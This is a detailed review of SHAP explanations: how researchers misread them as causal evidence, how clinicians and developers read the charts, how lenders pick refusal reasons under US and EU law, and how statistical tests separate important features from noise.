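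Suppose x1 causes an outcome, x2 is an exact copy of x1 that has no effect of its own, and training produces the model f = x2. The marginal SHAP values correctly give all the credit to x2, the only input the model uses. But a researcher who took the scores as facts about the world would conclude that x2 causes the outcome and x1 is irrelevant.

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, measured how often business researchers treat explanations of a model as evidence about the data. They reviewed 181 papers that relied on SHAP or LIME, 94% of which used SHAP, and judged that 42.5% did this. Some researchers took SHAP values to show which smartphone features customers prefer or what satisfies hotel guests. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125.

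These rates depend on how one reads the papers' wording. A sentence saying that SHAP ranks the factors relevant to customer churn could be a claim about customers or a loose description of a model. Wang and colleagues had both people and a language model classify each paper, then resolved the disagreements, but some borderline cases must remain. These cases alone probably do not explain the difference between leading journals and the rest, because it is so large.

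Wang and colleagues tested whether this inference leads to errors, using simulated data for which they knew the true relationships. They created 81 datasets of 5,000 cases each, varying the number of features, how strongly the features were correlated, and the numbers of nonlinear terms and interactions in the formula for the outcome. For each dataset, they searched several types of model for the most accurate one, explained it, and compared the explanation with the formula in two ways.

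- **Direction.** They changed one feature by a small amount, held the others fixed and checked whether its SHAP value moved the same way as the true outcome. The score is the share of such changes on which the two agreed, so guessing would give about 0.5.
- **Strength.** They ranked the features by mean absolute SHAP value, once for the trained model and once for the true formula. The score is the rank correlation between the two lists, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

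On average, SHAP did well on both tests and recovered directions better than LIME. But its results were much worse on some datasets, where its lowest strength scores were around 0.5. With five features, a ranking gets that score if it swaps the first feature with the third and the fourth with the fifth.

Wang and colleagues call this severe misranking. It would mislead someone who wanted to know the most important feature, though a rank correlation of 0.5 is still much better than chance. LIME's lowest direction scores were also around 0.5, which on that test is no better than chance.

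The tests were lenient in two ways. First, the "true" ranking was itself a SHAP ranking, so the strength test shows how well a trained model can stand in for the real process, but not whether mean absolute SHAP value is a good measure of importance. Second, the simulated outcomes depended only on random noise and on features in the dataset. Real outcomes usually have unrecorded causes too, and a feature correlated with one can get credit for it however well the model is trained.

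More accurate models had better explanations. Among models with accuracies between 70% and 90%, each additional five percentage points of accuracy was associated with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction score. But high accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. When Wang and colleagues took the ten best models for each dataset, all within three percentage points of one another in accuracy, a typical feature's rank varied by about a tenth of the length of the list. In one dataset of 20 features, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another. Of the properties they varied, correlation between features harmed the explanations most, presumably because correlated features can replace one another without making the predictions worse.

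The more closely the ten models' SHAP rankings agreed on a dataset, the closer they were to the true ranking, with a correlation of 0.79. Agreement between the models' predictions had almost no correlation with how accurate the rankings were (0.09). A researcher can therefore get some idea of how reliable a SHAP ranking is by training several good models and comparing their explanations, which almost none of the health-record studies seem to have done.

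The check works less well for directions, where the correlation was only 0.33. It also can't detect an error that all the models share, such as crediting a feature that stands in for an unrecorded cause. Averaging the ten models' SHAP values improved the directions somewhat, but the worst cases remained.

Wang and colleagues recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study of restaurant survival by Zhang and Luo, who used SHAP to find promising features and then estimated their effects with a method designed for causal questions. This is a sensible way to use SHAP, and it partly answers the defence that SHAP has contributed to real discoveries, because SHAP values aren't the evidence for a discovery that has passed an independent test.

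### A whole model in one ranking

Even a researcher who makes claims only about the model can misread it by relying on one list of its most important features. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) compared the usual ranking by mean absolute SHAP value with three alternatives. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research, included Scott Lundberg, who had helped create SHAP.

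They used one model that predicts from census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year, and another that predicts the risk of death from health records.

| Way of ranking features | What puts a feature near the top | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | a large effect on average | in the income model, capital gain is third and capital loss eighth |
| Range (highest score minus lowest) | a very large effect in at least a few cases | in the income model, capital loss is second |
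| Typical range (95th percentile minus 5th) | a large effect in a sizeable group of cases | in the mortality model, white blood cell count ranks high but red blood cell count does not, though both have a large full range |
| Frequency in the top three | often one of the three largest scores for a case | in the income model, hours worked is in the top three for 34% of people and capital gain for 20% |

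The last row reverses the order in the usual ranking, where capital gain averages 0.73 and hours worked 0.43. A feature that scores 3.65 for one person in five and zero for everyone else would also average 0.73. Someone who saw only the average might assume capital gain mattered moderately to most predictions, when for most people it was not among the main reasons.

Okeson and colleagues first interviewed ten developers who had experience with such tools. All ten used the default ranking somewhere in their work, although some knew that it could hide features that are rarely present but very influential. In a second study, seven of them each received a model with the default ranking, a summary plot and a dependence plot for every feature. They described what the model had learned and how they would debug it, then repeated the task with all four rankings.

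With the default ranking, most participants explained the model mainly by the few features at the top of the list. When they had four rankings, they became less sure. One said, "I'm not sure which one to trust." Another noticed that capital gain was high in some rankings and low in others, and traced the difference to outliers in the data. A third used how often each feature ranked in the top three to find patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, almost certainly a missing or mistyped value.

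The participants could have found most of this in the first round, because the summary and dependence plots already showed the full distribution of scores, but they concentrated on the ranking. This weakens the argument that SHAP's charts protect readers from misleading averages.

Everyone in the study saw the default ranking first, so some of the later discoveries may have come from spending more time with the model. No one scored the answers for correctness, and feeling less certain is an improvement only if the earlier confidence was misplaced. Okeson and colleagues have some reason to think it was, because Kaur and colleagues, whom they cite, found that even experienced developers misuse interpretability tools and trust them too much.

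Readers given four rankings also face the new problem of how to combine them. Two participants independently tried to make a single list again by picking the features that ranked high in all four. Several worried about how long the comparison would take, and one said it would be easy to skip under pressure. The extra rankings seem worth the effort for finding errors in a model or its data. But they don't resolve the complaint that nobody agrees on how to read SHAP, because they give readers more options without a rule for choosing among them.

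### What clinicians like about the charts

Developers at least know what a SHAP value is. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German professionals who care for heart patients: twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist. Eight had never used AI at work. Each looked at a prediction for one patient, the risk that the patient's heart failure was about to worsen suddenly, based on seven laboratory values. They saw three explanations of it:

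- a SHAP bar chart of the seven values
- a table of counterfactuals, which are altered lab values that would have changed the prediction
- an "anchor", a rule stating that two of the lab values were enough to put the patient in the high-risk group

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first. They praised the bars and colors for giving a quick overview, and many said the chart helped them understand the prediction. Yet seven were at some point unsure what the values meant, even though the interviewers had briefly introduced each method. One cardiologist said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." According to Haas and colleagues, a short explanation cleared up the confusion, but they didn't test whether the participants could then read the chart correctly.

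The result is evidence against the view that people always want short explanations. The anchor was the sparsest of the three and came last in ten of the 15 rankings. Ten participants thought they learned little from it, and one complained that it reduced the patient to two lab values. Two participants ranked it first, though, and others thought it could suit a discharge letter or a doctor from another specialty. A SHAP chart with seven bars is also fairly short, so the rankings are weak evidence of what people would prefer for models with 50 or 100 features.

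Participants also asked for normal ranges on the SHAP chart. The request is reasonable, but it points to a likely misunderstanding. SHAP compares a patient with the background data, not with a healthy person. In the data behind this model, 95 of 173 observations came from patients whose condition had worsened. If the background cases came from the same data, a lab value far outside the normal range could get a score near zero because it was typical of these patients.

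Some participants wanted to go further and use the chart to guide treatment. One cardiologist said they would consider it when dosing medication and looking for problems such as anemia. Haas and colleagues count this as a sign that the explanation is useful, but it also treats a model's reasons as facts about the patient. A low hemoglobin value may well deserve investigation, but the reason to investigate is the lab result itself. A SHAP value can't show what would happen if a doctor corrected the low hemoglobin. One participant warned that the table of counterfactuals might prompt an unnecessary blood transfusion, and the SHAP chart carries a similar but less obvious risk.

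Ten participants liked that the SHAP chart matched their own clinical judgement. This is a weak test of an explanation because a chart can match a doctor's expectations and still misdescribe the model. Two experienced cardiologists had checked beforehand that the case and its explanations were medically plausible, so the interviews could not show whether doctors would notice a wrong explanation.

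Earlier research summarized by Haas and colleagues gives some reason for concern. In one study, radiologists who saw heatmaps explaining an AI system's output diagnosed more accurately than those who saw only the output, but they were less likely to overrule the system when it was wrong. X-ray heatmaps differ from SHAP charts of lab values, but both can make a wrong prediction look well founded. Two smaller studies, with ten and eleven clinicians, also found a preference for SHAP because it seemed simple or easy to interpret. The second study warned that SHAP could create a false sense of understanding and reinforce what clinicians already believed.

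Studies of any kind with clinicians are uncommon. Haas and colleagues cite a review of 213 papers on AI in cardiology in which almost half included no evaluation of their explanations and only 11% included feedback on them from health professionals.

### Turning the scores into prose

A language model could put SHAP scores into words for people who like the explanations but struggle with the numbers. Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, using a machine that crushes ore between two heavy rollers. An optimization program recommends the pressure and roller speed, but operators often distrust recommendations they can't understand. The researchers used SHAP to divide each change in the recommended settings among 22 inputs, such as the production target and the size of the incoming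 ore. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the scores and background on how the machine works, and had it write an explanation.

In their example, the recommended pressure falls from 125 to 122 bar. According to the text, a coarser product target lowers the pressure by about 3.5 bar, and coarser incoming ore raises it by about 0.5. These SHAP values are in units an operator uses every day, and they add up to the 3 bar change. The comparison is also clear, because the explanation starts from the previous settings rather than an average over background data. Few of the SHAP explanations in medicine or lending have such an obvious starting point.

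Two process engineers and a specialist in these machines gave informal feedback. They found the explanations helpful and accurate, but they consistently skipped the detailed breakdown of the scores and looked for the recommendation. One, who had no background in SHAP, said even the section explaining the SHAP values was unclear. In response, Darm and colleagues opened each explanation with a one-sentence summary, rounded the figures and removed the raw SHAP values.

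This is probably an improvement for an operator deciding whether to accept a small pressure change, but it makes the explanation harder to check. GPT-5 could leave out an input or overstate its effect, and a reader without the scores would have trouble noticing. SHAP doesn't specify which scores to mention, so GPT-5 also selects those. Kim and colleagues argue that a fixed procedure should select the important information before anyone turns it into text. The same scores would then at least lead to the same selection each time.

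Explaining SHAP values in prose also makes it easier to mistake a claim about the model for a claim about the world. In the ore example, the text says that the pressure should fall because the operator wants a coarser product. That is accurate, since the program calculates the pressure from the operator's target. If a language model explained a prediction of heart failure the same way, "because" would suggest a cause in the patient, although the SHAP values would support only a claim about the model.

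The feedback shows that three experts were satisfied, but not that they understood the recommendations better than they would have with a chart or no explanation. It is also unclear whether any of them was an operator, the intended reader, because the paper lists two engineers and a specialist but later mentions feedback from plant operators. Darm and colleagues leave a formal user study to future work. Such a study could measure understanding by asking operators to predict how the recommended pressure would change with a different batch of ore, or by putting deliberate mistakes in some explanations and counting how many they catch.

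## Picking a few reasons for a refused loan from a full list of scores

A lender that refuses someone credit in the United States has to give reasons that fit in a letter. If it scores applications with a machine learning model, it may have SHAP values for dozens of features and must choose a few to report. The law limits that choice but leaves much of it to the lender.

### What US law requires

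The duty to explain refusals dates from the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons or tell them they have a right to receive those reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on this duty, *Comment for 1002.9*.

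Under the commentary, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. There is no fixed number of reasons, but disclosing more than four is "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not omit any factor that was a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can cite "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short.

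These rules can conflict. If six features contributed about equally to a refusal, a letter with four reasons leaves out two that could equally be called principal, while a letter with all six gives more reasons than the CFPB considers helpful. Neither the statutes nor the regulation defines a principal reason well, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan point out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019).

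The commentary describes two acceptable ways to select reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people at or just above the passing score or of all applicants. Both methods suit a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each feature. For such a model, the applicant's shortfall on a feature is its marginal SHAP value with the sign reversed, if SHAP uses the same group as background data. SHAP is therefore a natural extension of what the rules already allow. But a model with interactions has no separate points for each feature, and the commentary gives no method for dividing a joint effect.

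The CFPB issued two circulars with guidance on complex models but withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The first, from 2022, confirmed that the duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to decisions made with complex algorithms. The second, from 2023, concerned the sample forms that list common reasons. Lenders often could not rely on that checklist, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023).

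The duty remains because it comes from the act and the regulation. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective July 21. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, which concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) confirms that the amendment left the notice requirements in place. A July 2026 trade article, National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports the agency's position that machine learning models do not relieve lenders of their disclosure duties. It is unclear whether this refers to new guidance or to the withdrawn circulars.

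### A European ruling on credit scores

European law puts more weight on whether the person can understand and contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The firm that carried out the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

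The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a firm claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

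A table of a hundred scores would probably be inadequate for the same reason as a description of every step, although the judgment does not mention SHAP. The court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. SHAP values don't provide that information, since they divide the difference between the applicant's result and a comparison group's average among the features. A letter that names only four factors might satisfy the American rules and still give a European applicant too little information.

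### How Shapley reason codes work

*Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at the bank Wells Fargo. The lender first picks a reference applicant whom the model would accept. It then calculates the gap between the refused applicant's predicted risk and the reference applicant's in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of no default.

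To divide this gap among the features, the method starts from the reference applicant and switches the features one at a time to the refused applicant's values. A feature's score is the change in log odds when it switches, averaged over all possible orders. This is the same calculation as marginal SHAP with a single background case. The features with the largest scores become the reasons.

Nair and colleagues tried the method on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features and a neural network. They refused anyone whose predicted risk of default was above 25%, and their reference applicant had a risk of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a risk of 29.4%, which is 3.24 higher than the reference applicant's in log-odds. Two features accounted for most of that gap: a short credit history (1.93) and recent credit inquiries (1.01).

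The scores for a second applicant, with a risk of 85.8%, show the trouble with correlated columns. The four largest were 1.85 for accounts 30 days past due, 1.71 for the amount past due, 1.57 for a short credit history and 0.98 for accounts 60 days past due. A letter listing all four would give late payment as a reason three times. The repetition would do little harm here, because the next largest score was only 0.03, but in another case it could keep a different reason off the list.

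These examples illustrate the method but don't establish how well it works in general. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organization, ran a broader test of explanation tools on lending models. According to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a short paper from the project, the researchers judged tools from seven technology companies and from open-source projects, including SHAP, on fidelity, consistency and usability. FinRegLab (2023) found that some of the tools could reliably identify features important for regulatory purposes, even in complex models. FinRegLab's fact sheet *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) expresses "cautious optimism".

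That is encouraging for lenders who choose their tool carefully, but even a tool that scores every column correctly can leave them with a bad list of reasons.

### Debt recorded in three columns

Suppose a lender records debt in three columns: the total owed, the monthly repayments and the share of available credit in use. For one refused applicant, each column scores 0.10 towards the refusal, because the model spreads the effect of debt across all three. Four other features score 0.20, 0.18, 0.15 and 0.12. The lender reports the four features with the highest scores as its reasons.

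| Place | Columns scored separately | Score | Debt columns grouped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short credit history | 0.20 | Debt | 0.30 |
| 2 | Recent inquiries | 0.18 | Short credit history | 0.20 |
| 3 | Missed payments | 0.15 | Recent inquiries | 0.18 |
| 4 | Time in current job | 0.12 | Missed payments | 0.15 |
| Left out | Three debt columns | 0.10 each | Time in current job | 0.12 |

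Debt is the largest cause of the refusal, accounting for 0.30 of the total 0.95, yet the first letter doesn't mention it. The applicant might wait for a longer credit history and never think of paying off a loan. Every score is correct, but the letter should rank causes instead of individual columns. A cutoff doesn't help, because any cutoff low enough to keep the debt columns also keeps all the others.

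Grouping the columns makes debt the top reason and drops time in the current job from the list. The four reasons now cover 87% of the total, up from 68%. If debt doesn't interact with the other features, its group score is the sum of the three column scores. Otherwise the two figures generally differ, as Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) note in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. When Nair and colleagues merged their ten features into five groups, the second applicant's late payments scored 4.48, slightly less than the separate columns' total of 4.55. Credit history rose from 1.57 to 1.79, and the letter would need only those two reasons.

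The lender still has to decide which features to group together. If it also merged the short credit history and the missed payments into a "credit record" group, that group would score 0.35 and rank above debt. Broad groups also give vague reasons, and the regulation requires specific ones. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a high score for a group covering credit cards doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit.

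Scoring each column only by what it adds to the others would be worse. If two columns record the same missed payment, as in an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, both score zero and the missed payment doesn't appear in the letter.

### Is the largest share the best reason?

Even with sensible groups, the factor with the largest share of the gap may not be the one the applicant most needs to know about. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

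The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, 2 to each factor, so a letter with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the other two factors alone would have lowered the log odds by 4. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, nothing in the letter would prompt the applicant to check it. A letter with four reasons would list all the factors, so the harm in this example comes from combining the split with a very short list.

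Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can instead leave a joint effect uncounted. Suppose a model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the law don't determine which method to use. Dividing the joint effect between the factors avoids counting it twice, but knowing which single change would help most may be more useful to an applicant who wants to find errors or improve the application.

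Useful advice also depends on facts that are not in the model. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose refusal letter cites low income. Changing jobs might raise their income, but would also reset their length of employment, which the lender may consider too.

The choice of comparison group can affect the leading reason for a refusal more than the accuracy of the model does. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated refused applicants and compared each with two groups of people who had narrowly passed, one chosen at random and the other for similarity to the applicant. Switching between the groups changed the leading reason for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula for risk, with the comparison group unchanged, changed it for about 7%. Both groups fit the commentary's description of people just above the passing score, so two lenders could follow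 the same official method and send an applicant letters with different reasons.

### What the software can shorten

The shap library has two ways to produce a shorter list, but neither would identify debt as a reason in the example. The first is a display limit. The waterfall plot, which explains one prediction, shows ten rows by default and combines any remaining features in the last one. With a limit of five rows, it would show the four other features and then a row labelled "3 other features" with a score of 0.30, so the chart would include debt, the largest cause, without naming it.

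The second is the l1_reg option in Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP fits a regression to the model's outputs for many subsets of features. With l1_reg, it first uses a lasso to select features, then estimates scores for those and gives the rest zero. Users can set the number of features or let a statistical criterion choose it. Recent versions keep ten by default, so a user with more than ten features may get a sparse explanation without asking for one.

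This regression records only whether each feature is present in a subset. Nothing in it indicates that three of the columns measure debt, so if the user asks for four features, it drops all three. The library still makes the scores add up to 0.95, so the debt columns' share is spread over the four remaining features. In a model without interactions, each of them gains 0.075, and credit history rises from 0.20 to 0.275. A reader would then see four scores that appear to explain the whole refusal. The display limit at least leaves the original scores unchanged.

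### A short list or a full one

One argument for short lists is that they match how people explain things to each other. The computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy and psychology in 2019 and concluded that people seldom expect a complete list of causes and usually select one or two. Molnar's objection that SHAP uses all the features rests on the same idea. Barocas and colleagues add that models can use so many features that an explanation covering every one would overwhelm the applicant.

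Defenders of SHAP can reply that anyone can shorten a full list later, but nobody can recover the missing features from a list of four. The debt example supports them, because a reader who sees all seven scores can add up the scores for the three debt columns and notice the mistake. This is a good reason for a lender to calculate and keep the full list, although doing so helps applicants less because they see only the letter.

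Barocas and colleagues warn that partial disclosure gives the lender power over the applicant, because the lender can choose reasons that serve its own interests. A lender that calculates every score still has this power. From the same seven scores, it could list debt first in the letter or leave it out, and in either case claim to have given the four largest. This would be harder if the lender had to set its groups and comparison applicants before scoring anyone, and keep the full scores so that an examiner could reproduce the letter.

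## Statistical tests that separate important features from noise

A lender that must give four reasons can take the four largest scores, but the scores don't show whether the fourth reflects a real pattern or chance in training. Even a feature that is pure noise can get a small nonzero score, so zero doesn't work as a cutoff. Several research groups have therefore used statistical tests to look for one. Each test starts with a null hypothesis, usually that a feature has no effect. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers commonly reject the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

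### Comparing features with artificial noise

One way to judge a score is to see how large a score noise gets from the same model. *BorutaShap* (2020), a software package by Eoghan Keany for tree-based models, does this with shuffled copies:

1. Add a copy of every feature with its values in random order, which breaks any link to the outcome.
2. Train the model on the real and shuffled columns together and compute their SHAP values.
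3. Record a hit for each real feature that scores higher than the best shuffled copy.
4. Repeat with new copies and count the hits.

The null hypothesis is that a feature beats the best shuffled copy in half of the runs. A feature that does so in 15 of 20 runs has a p-value of about 0.02. This standard is strict, because a useless column competing with 100 shuffled ones would come first only about once in 101 runs, and it gets stricter as the number of features grows. According to *Boruta-Shap-Plus*, an updated fork, nobody was maintaining the original library any more.

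*Powershap* (Verhaeghe, Van Der Donckt and colleagues, 2022) adds only one artificial column, filled with random numbers, and trains the model at least ten times, each time with new random numbers and a new split of the data. Each run computes mean absolute SHAP values on the held-out 20% of cases. The method then averages the random column's score over all runs. A feature's p-value is the share of runs in which it scored below that average, and the default threshold is 0.01. After the first ten runs, the software estimates how many more it needs to detect real effects reliably.

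Verhaeghe and colleagues state the null hypothesis as the random feature being no more important than the tested one. Their rule needs the reverse, that the tested feature is no more important than the random one, because it counts a small p-value in the tested feature's favour.

The p-value threshold of 0.01 also doesn't guarantee a 1% error rate. With ten runs, a feature passes only if it beats the noise average every time, which gives a p-value of 0. The standard formula adds 1 to both the number of failures and the number of runs, so ten runs with no failures would give 1/11, or about 0.09. A feature would need at least 100 runs to get below 0.01. Verhaeghe and colleagues acknowledge that their p-values are too small and accept this to save computing time.

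The comparison is also weak because the software redraws the random column in every run but keeps the real columns the same. A useless column that happens to correlate with the outcome in the dataset therefore keeps its advantage in every run. This may explain some of the noise features that PowerSHAP selects.

*LLpowershap* (Madakkatel and Hyppönen, 2024) changed both the score and the noise. Its scores divide the model's logistic loss on cases not used in training among the features. Logistic loss measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual outcomes, and a feature gets credit only if it reduces this loss. A model can rely on a noise column without predicting new cases any better, and in the paper's simulations the noise scores were 1.5 to 4 times lower on unseen data than on training data.

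They also add five noise columns with differently shaped distributions and take the highest-scoring one in each run. The null hypothesis is that a feature's scores across runs have the same distribution as these highest noise scores. They use a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, to check whether the feature's scores tend to be higher.

The next table shows results from their simulations with 500 features and 5,000 cases. It includes shapicant, a method that shuffles the outcome instead of the features and retrains the model. The last column is an average over simulations with different numbers of informative features.

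| Method | Found of 50 informative | Found of 250 informative | Found of 450 informative | Noise features kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLpowershap | 50 | 201 | 244 | 0.88 |
| PowerSHAP | 50 | 214 | 260 | 3.92 |
| BorutaSHAP | 34 | 66 | 63 | 0.04 |
| shapicant | 42 | 85 | 81 | 1.04 |

BorutaSHAP kept almost no noise but missed most of the informative features when there were many, as expected from its strict standard. LLpowershap kept less noise than PowerSHAP but found somewhat fewer informative features in the two hardest settings. With 10,000 cases, LLpowershap found 374 of the 450 informative features and BorutaSHAP found 135. A feature that fails one of these tests may therefore be an informative one that the model had too little data to learn.

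The simulations contained no duplicated or redundant features. Verhaeghe and colleagues, whose design Madakkatel and Hyppönen followed, left out such features because they are informative, so comparing them with noise cannot show that they are redundant. These methods therefore address the complaint about irrelevant features but not the one about redundant features.

The cutoff also depends on the model. In the original study, which used CatBoost, PowerSHAP kept 22 of 500 features on the Madelon dataset and 105 of 784 on a dataset of handwritten digits. When Madakkatel and Hyppönen used the same datasets and splits with XGBoost, another kind of boosted trees, PowerSHAP kept 10 and 43. One likely reason is that XGBoost tends to use only one of several perfectly correlated features, while CatBoost uses them all.

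### Regressing the outcome on the scores

These methods all train the model repeatedly, but *shap-select* (Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues, 2024) needs only one training run. It computes SHAP values on validation data, then fits a regression that predicts the actual outcome from those values. If the model were perfect, its SHAP values would add up to the outcome (apart from a constant), and every coefficient would be 1. The null hypothesis is that a feature's coefficient is 0, meaning that its SHAP values don't improve the prediction. The method drops features whose coefficients are negative or not significant at the 5% level.

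For a linear model, this test is the ordinary significance test on new data, because each feature's marginal SHAP values are its own values shifted and rescaled. Take f = 3a + b + 0.05c from the first section, and suppose the outcome is f plus random noise, with all three features and the noise independent and of variance 1. With n validation cases, the test statistic for c is about 0.05√n, and the usual cutoff is 1.96. So c would usually fail with 150 cases, have an even chance of passing with about 1,500, and almost certainly pass with 15,000, although its effect is the same size each time.

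Unlike the comparisons with noise, shap-select can remove duplicates. Two identical features would both look insignificant, because neither adds anything to the other. The method therefore removes one feature at a time, starting with the least significant, and refits the regression after each removal, so it keeps one of the two.

Kraev and colleagues tested shap-select on one dataset of 284,807 card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. It kept 6 of the 30 features, and they write that it performed best on the test data. But their table shows a slightly better result for Boruta, the method behind BorutaSHAP, which kept 11 features and took over four times as long. The accuracies correspond to 23 errors for shap-select, 21 for Boruta and 25 for the full model, among about 57,000 test transactions. These differences are too small to establish which selection is best, but they suggest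 that six features were enough.

### CLE-SH: from a table of scores to a written report

Kim and colleagues designed CLE-SH to replace the round-number cutoffs they had found in biomedical papers. The user supplies the data and the SHAP values, and the package needs no further training. It first decides how many features to discuss:

1. It ranks the features by mean absolute SHAP value.
2. It tests each feature against the next one down. The null hypothesis is that the two have absolute SHAP values of the same size. The package uses a paired t-test if both sets of values look normally distributed and a Wilcoxon rank-sum test otherwise.
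3. It marks a possible cut wherever the p-value is below 0.05.
4. Among the cuts that leave between 10 and 20 features, it picks the one with the largest distance to the next cut.

The last step appears to favour a cut followed by a long run of features with no significant differences between neighbours. For example, if there were cuts after the 10th, 11th, 15th and 17th features, the package would keep the first 11.

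Two neighbouring features in the ranking can differ significantly even if both are useless or both are essential, so a significant difference doesn't show that the upper one matters or that the lower one is noise. The rank-sum test can also give the opposite order from the ranking. Suppose one feature scores 3.65 for a fifth of people and 0 for everyone else, and the next scores 0.70 for everyone. The first has the higher average, 0.73 against 0.70, but the second scores higher for 80% of people. The test would show a clear difference in favour of the second, and CLE-SH would treat the gap between them as a possible place to divide the ranking.

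Kim and colleagues tested the package with boosted trees on five medical datasets. AUC measures how well a model separates the two outcomes, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Features kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolic syndrome | 2,009 | 17 | 17 | 0.96 |
| Breast cancer | 198 | 31 | 11 | 0.72 |
| Heart failure | 299 | 12 | 12 | 0.90 |
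| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | 19 | 13 | 0.77 |
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 1,569 | 283 | 12 | 0.99 |

The package kept every feature on two of the five datasets and 11 to 13 features on the others, which is close to the habit it was meant to replace. The limits of 10 and 20 largely explain this. With the default settings, the package would return at least 10 features even if only three mattered, and at most 20 even if 40 of the 283 mattered. Users can change the limits, but they would need a reason for the new ones. The tests also don't use the outcome, so they work the same way for a poor model as for a good one.

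The second part of CLE-SH, which examines each selected feature according to its type, is more useful. For a feature with a few categories, it tests whether the average SHAP value in each category differs from zero and whether the categories differ from one another. For a continuous feature, it fits a straight line, a quadratic curve and an S-shaped curve to the SHAP values, and keeps the significant fit with the smallest error.

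Of the 51 continuous features in the five datasets, 39 were assigned an S-shaped curve, 9 a quadratic and 3 a line. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that a ranking isn't enough, because most of the relationships are not linear. They are probably right, but the comparison favours curves. A quadratic can always fit at least as closely as a line, and the S-shaped curve has four adjustable parameters, while the line has two.

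To test for interactions, the package first uses a function in the shap library to find the feature that seems to interact most with each selected feature. It then splits the cases by the value of that second feature, using the average if it is continuous, and tests whether the pattern differs between the groups. In the metabolic syndrome data, a single curve for waist circumference fitted badly, but splitting the cases by sex revealed a separate S-shaped curve for each sex, which a reader of a summary plot would probably miss.

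CLE-SH then uses fixed rules to turn the significant patterns into sentences. According to Kim and colleagues' software page, it can also put the results in a PDF report.

Kim and colleagues recommend the package for exploring data rather than confirming results, and warn that very large samples can make negligible effects significant. Suppose two neighbouring features differ by 0.001 on average, and the difference varies between cases with a standard deviation of 0.05. The t-statistic is then 0.02√n, which exceeds 1.96 at about 9,600 cases. With enough data, almost every neighbouring pair would differ significantly. Every number from 10 to 20 would then be a possible cut, each one place from the next, and the rule would give no basis for choosing among them.

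CLE-SH also treats the SHAP values as fixed measurements, although another training run would have produced different ones. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026) address this source of error in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*. They want a confidence interval for the mean absolute SHAP value that a feature would have if the model predicted the true average outcome for every case. Averaging the absolute SHAP values from a trained model gives a biased estimate of this quantity, and the bias shrinks too slowly for an ordinary confidence interval to be valid.

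Whitehouse and colleagues' estimator adds two corrections, one for errors in the estimated scores and one for errors in the model. The absolute value is also difficult to handle because it has a sharp corner at zero, so they replace it with a smooth curve that gets closer to it as the sample grows. They say no earlier method gave confidence intervals for this widely used quantity. The method is less general because it assumes that mixtures of different cases' feature values could occur in reality, which is false when one column is an exact copy of another.

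### SHAP-XRT: a test for each marginal contribution

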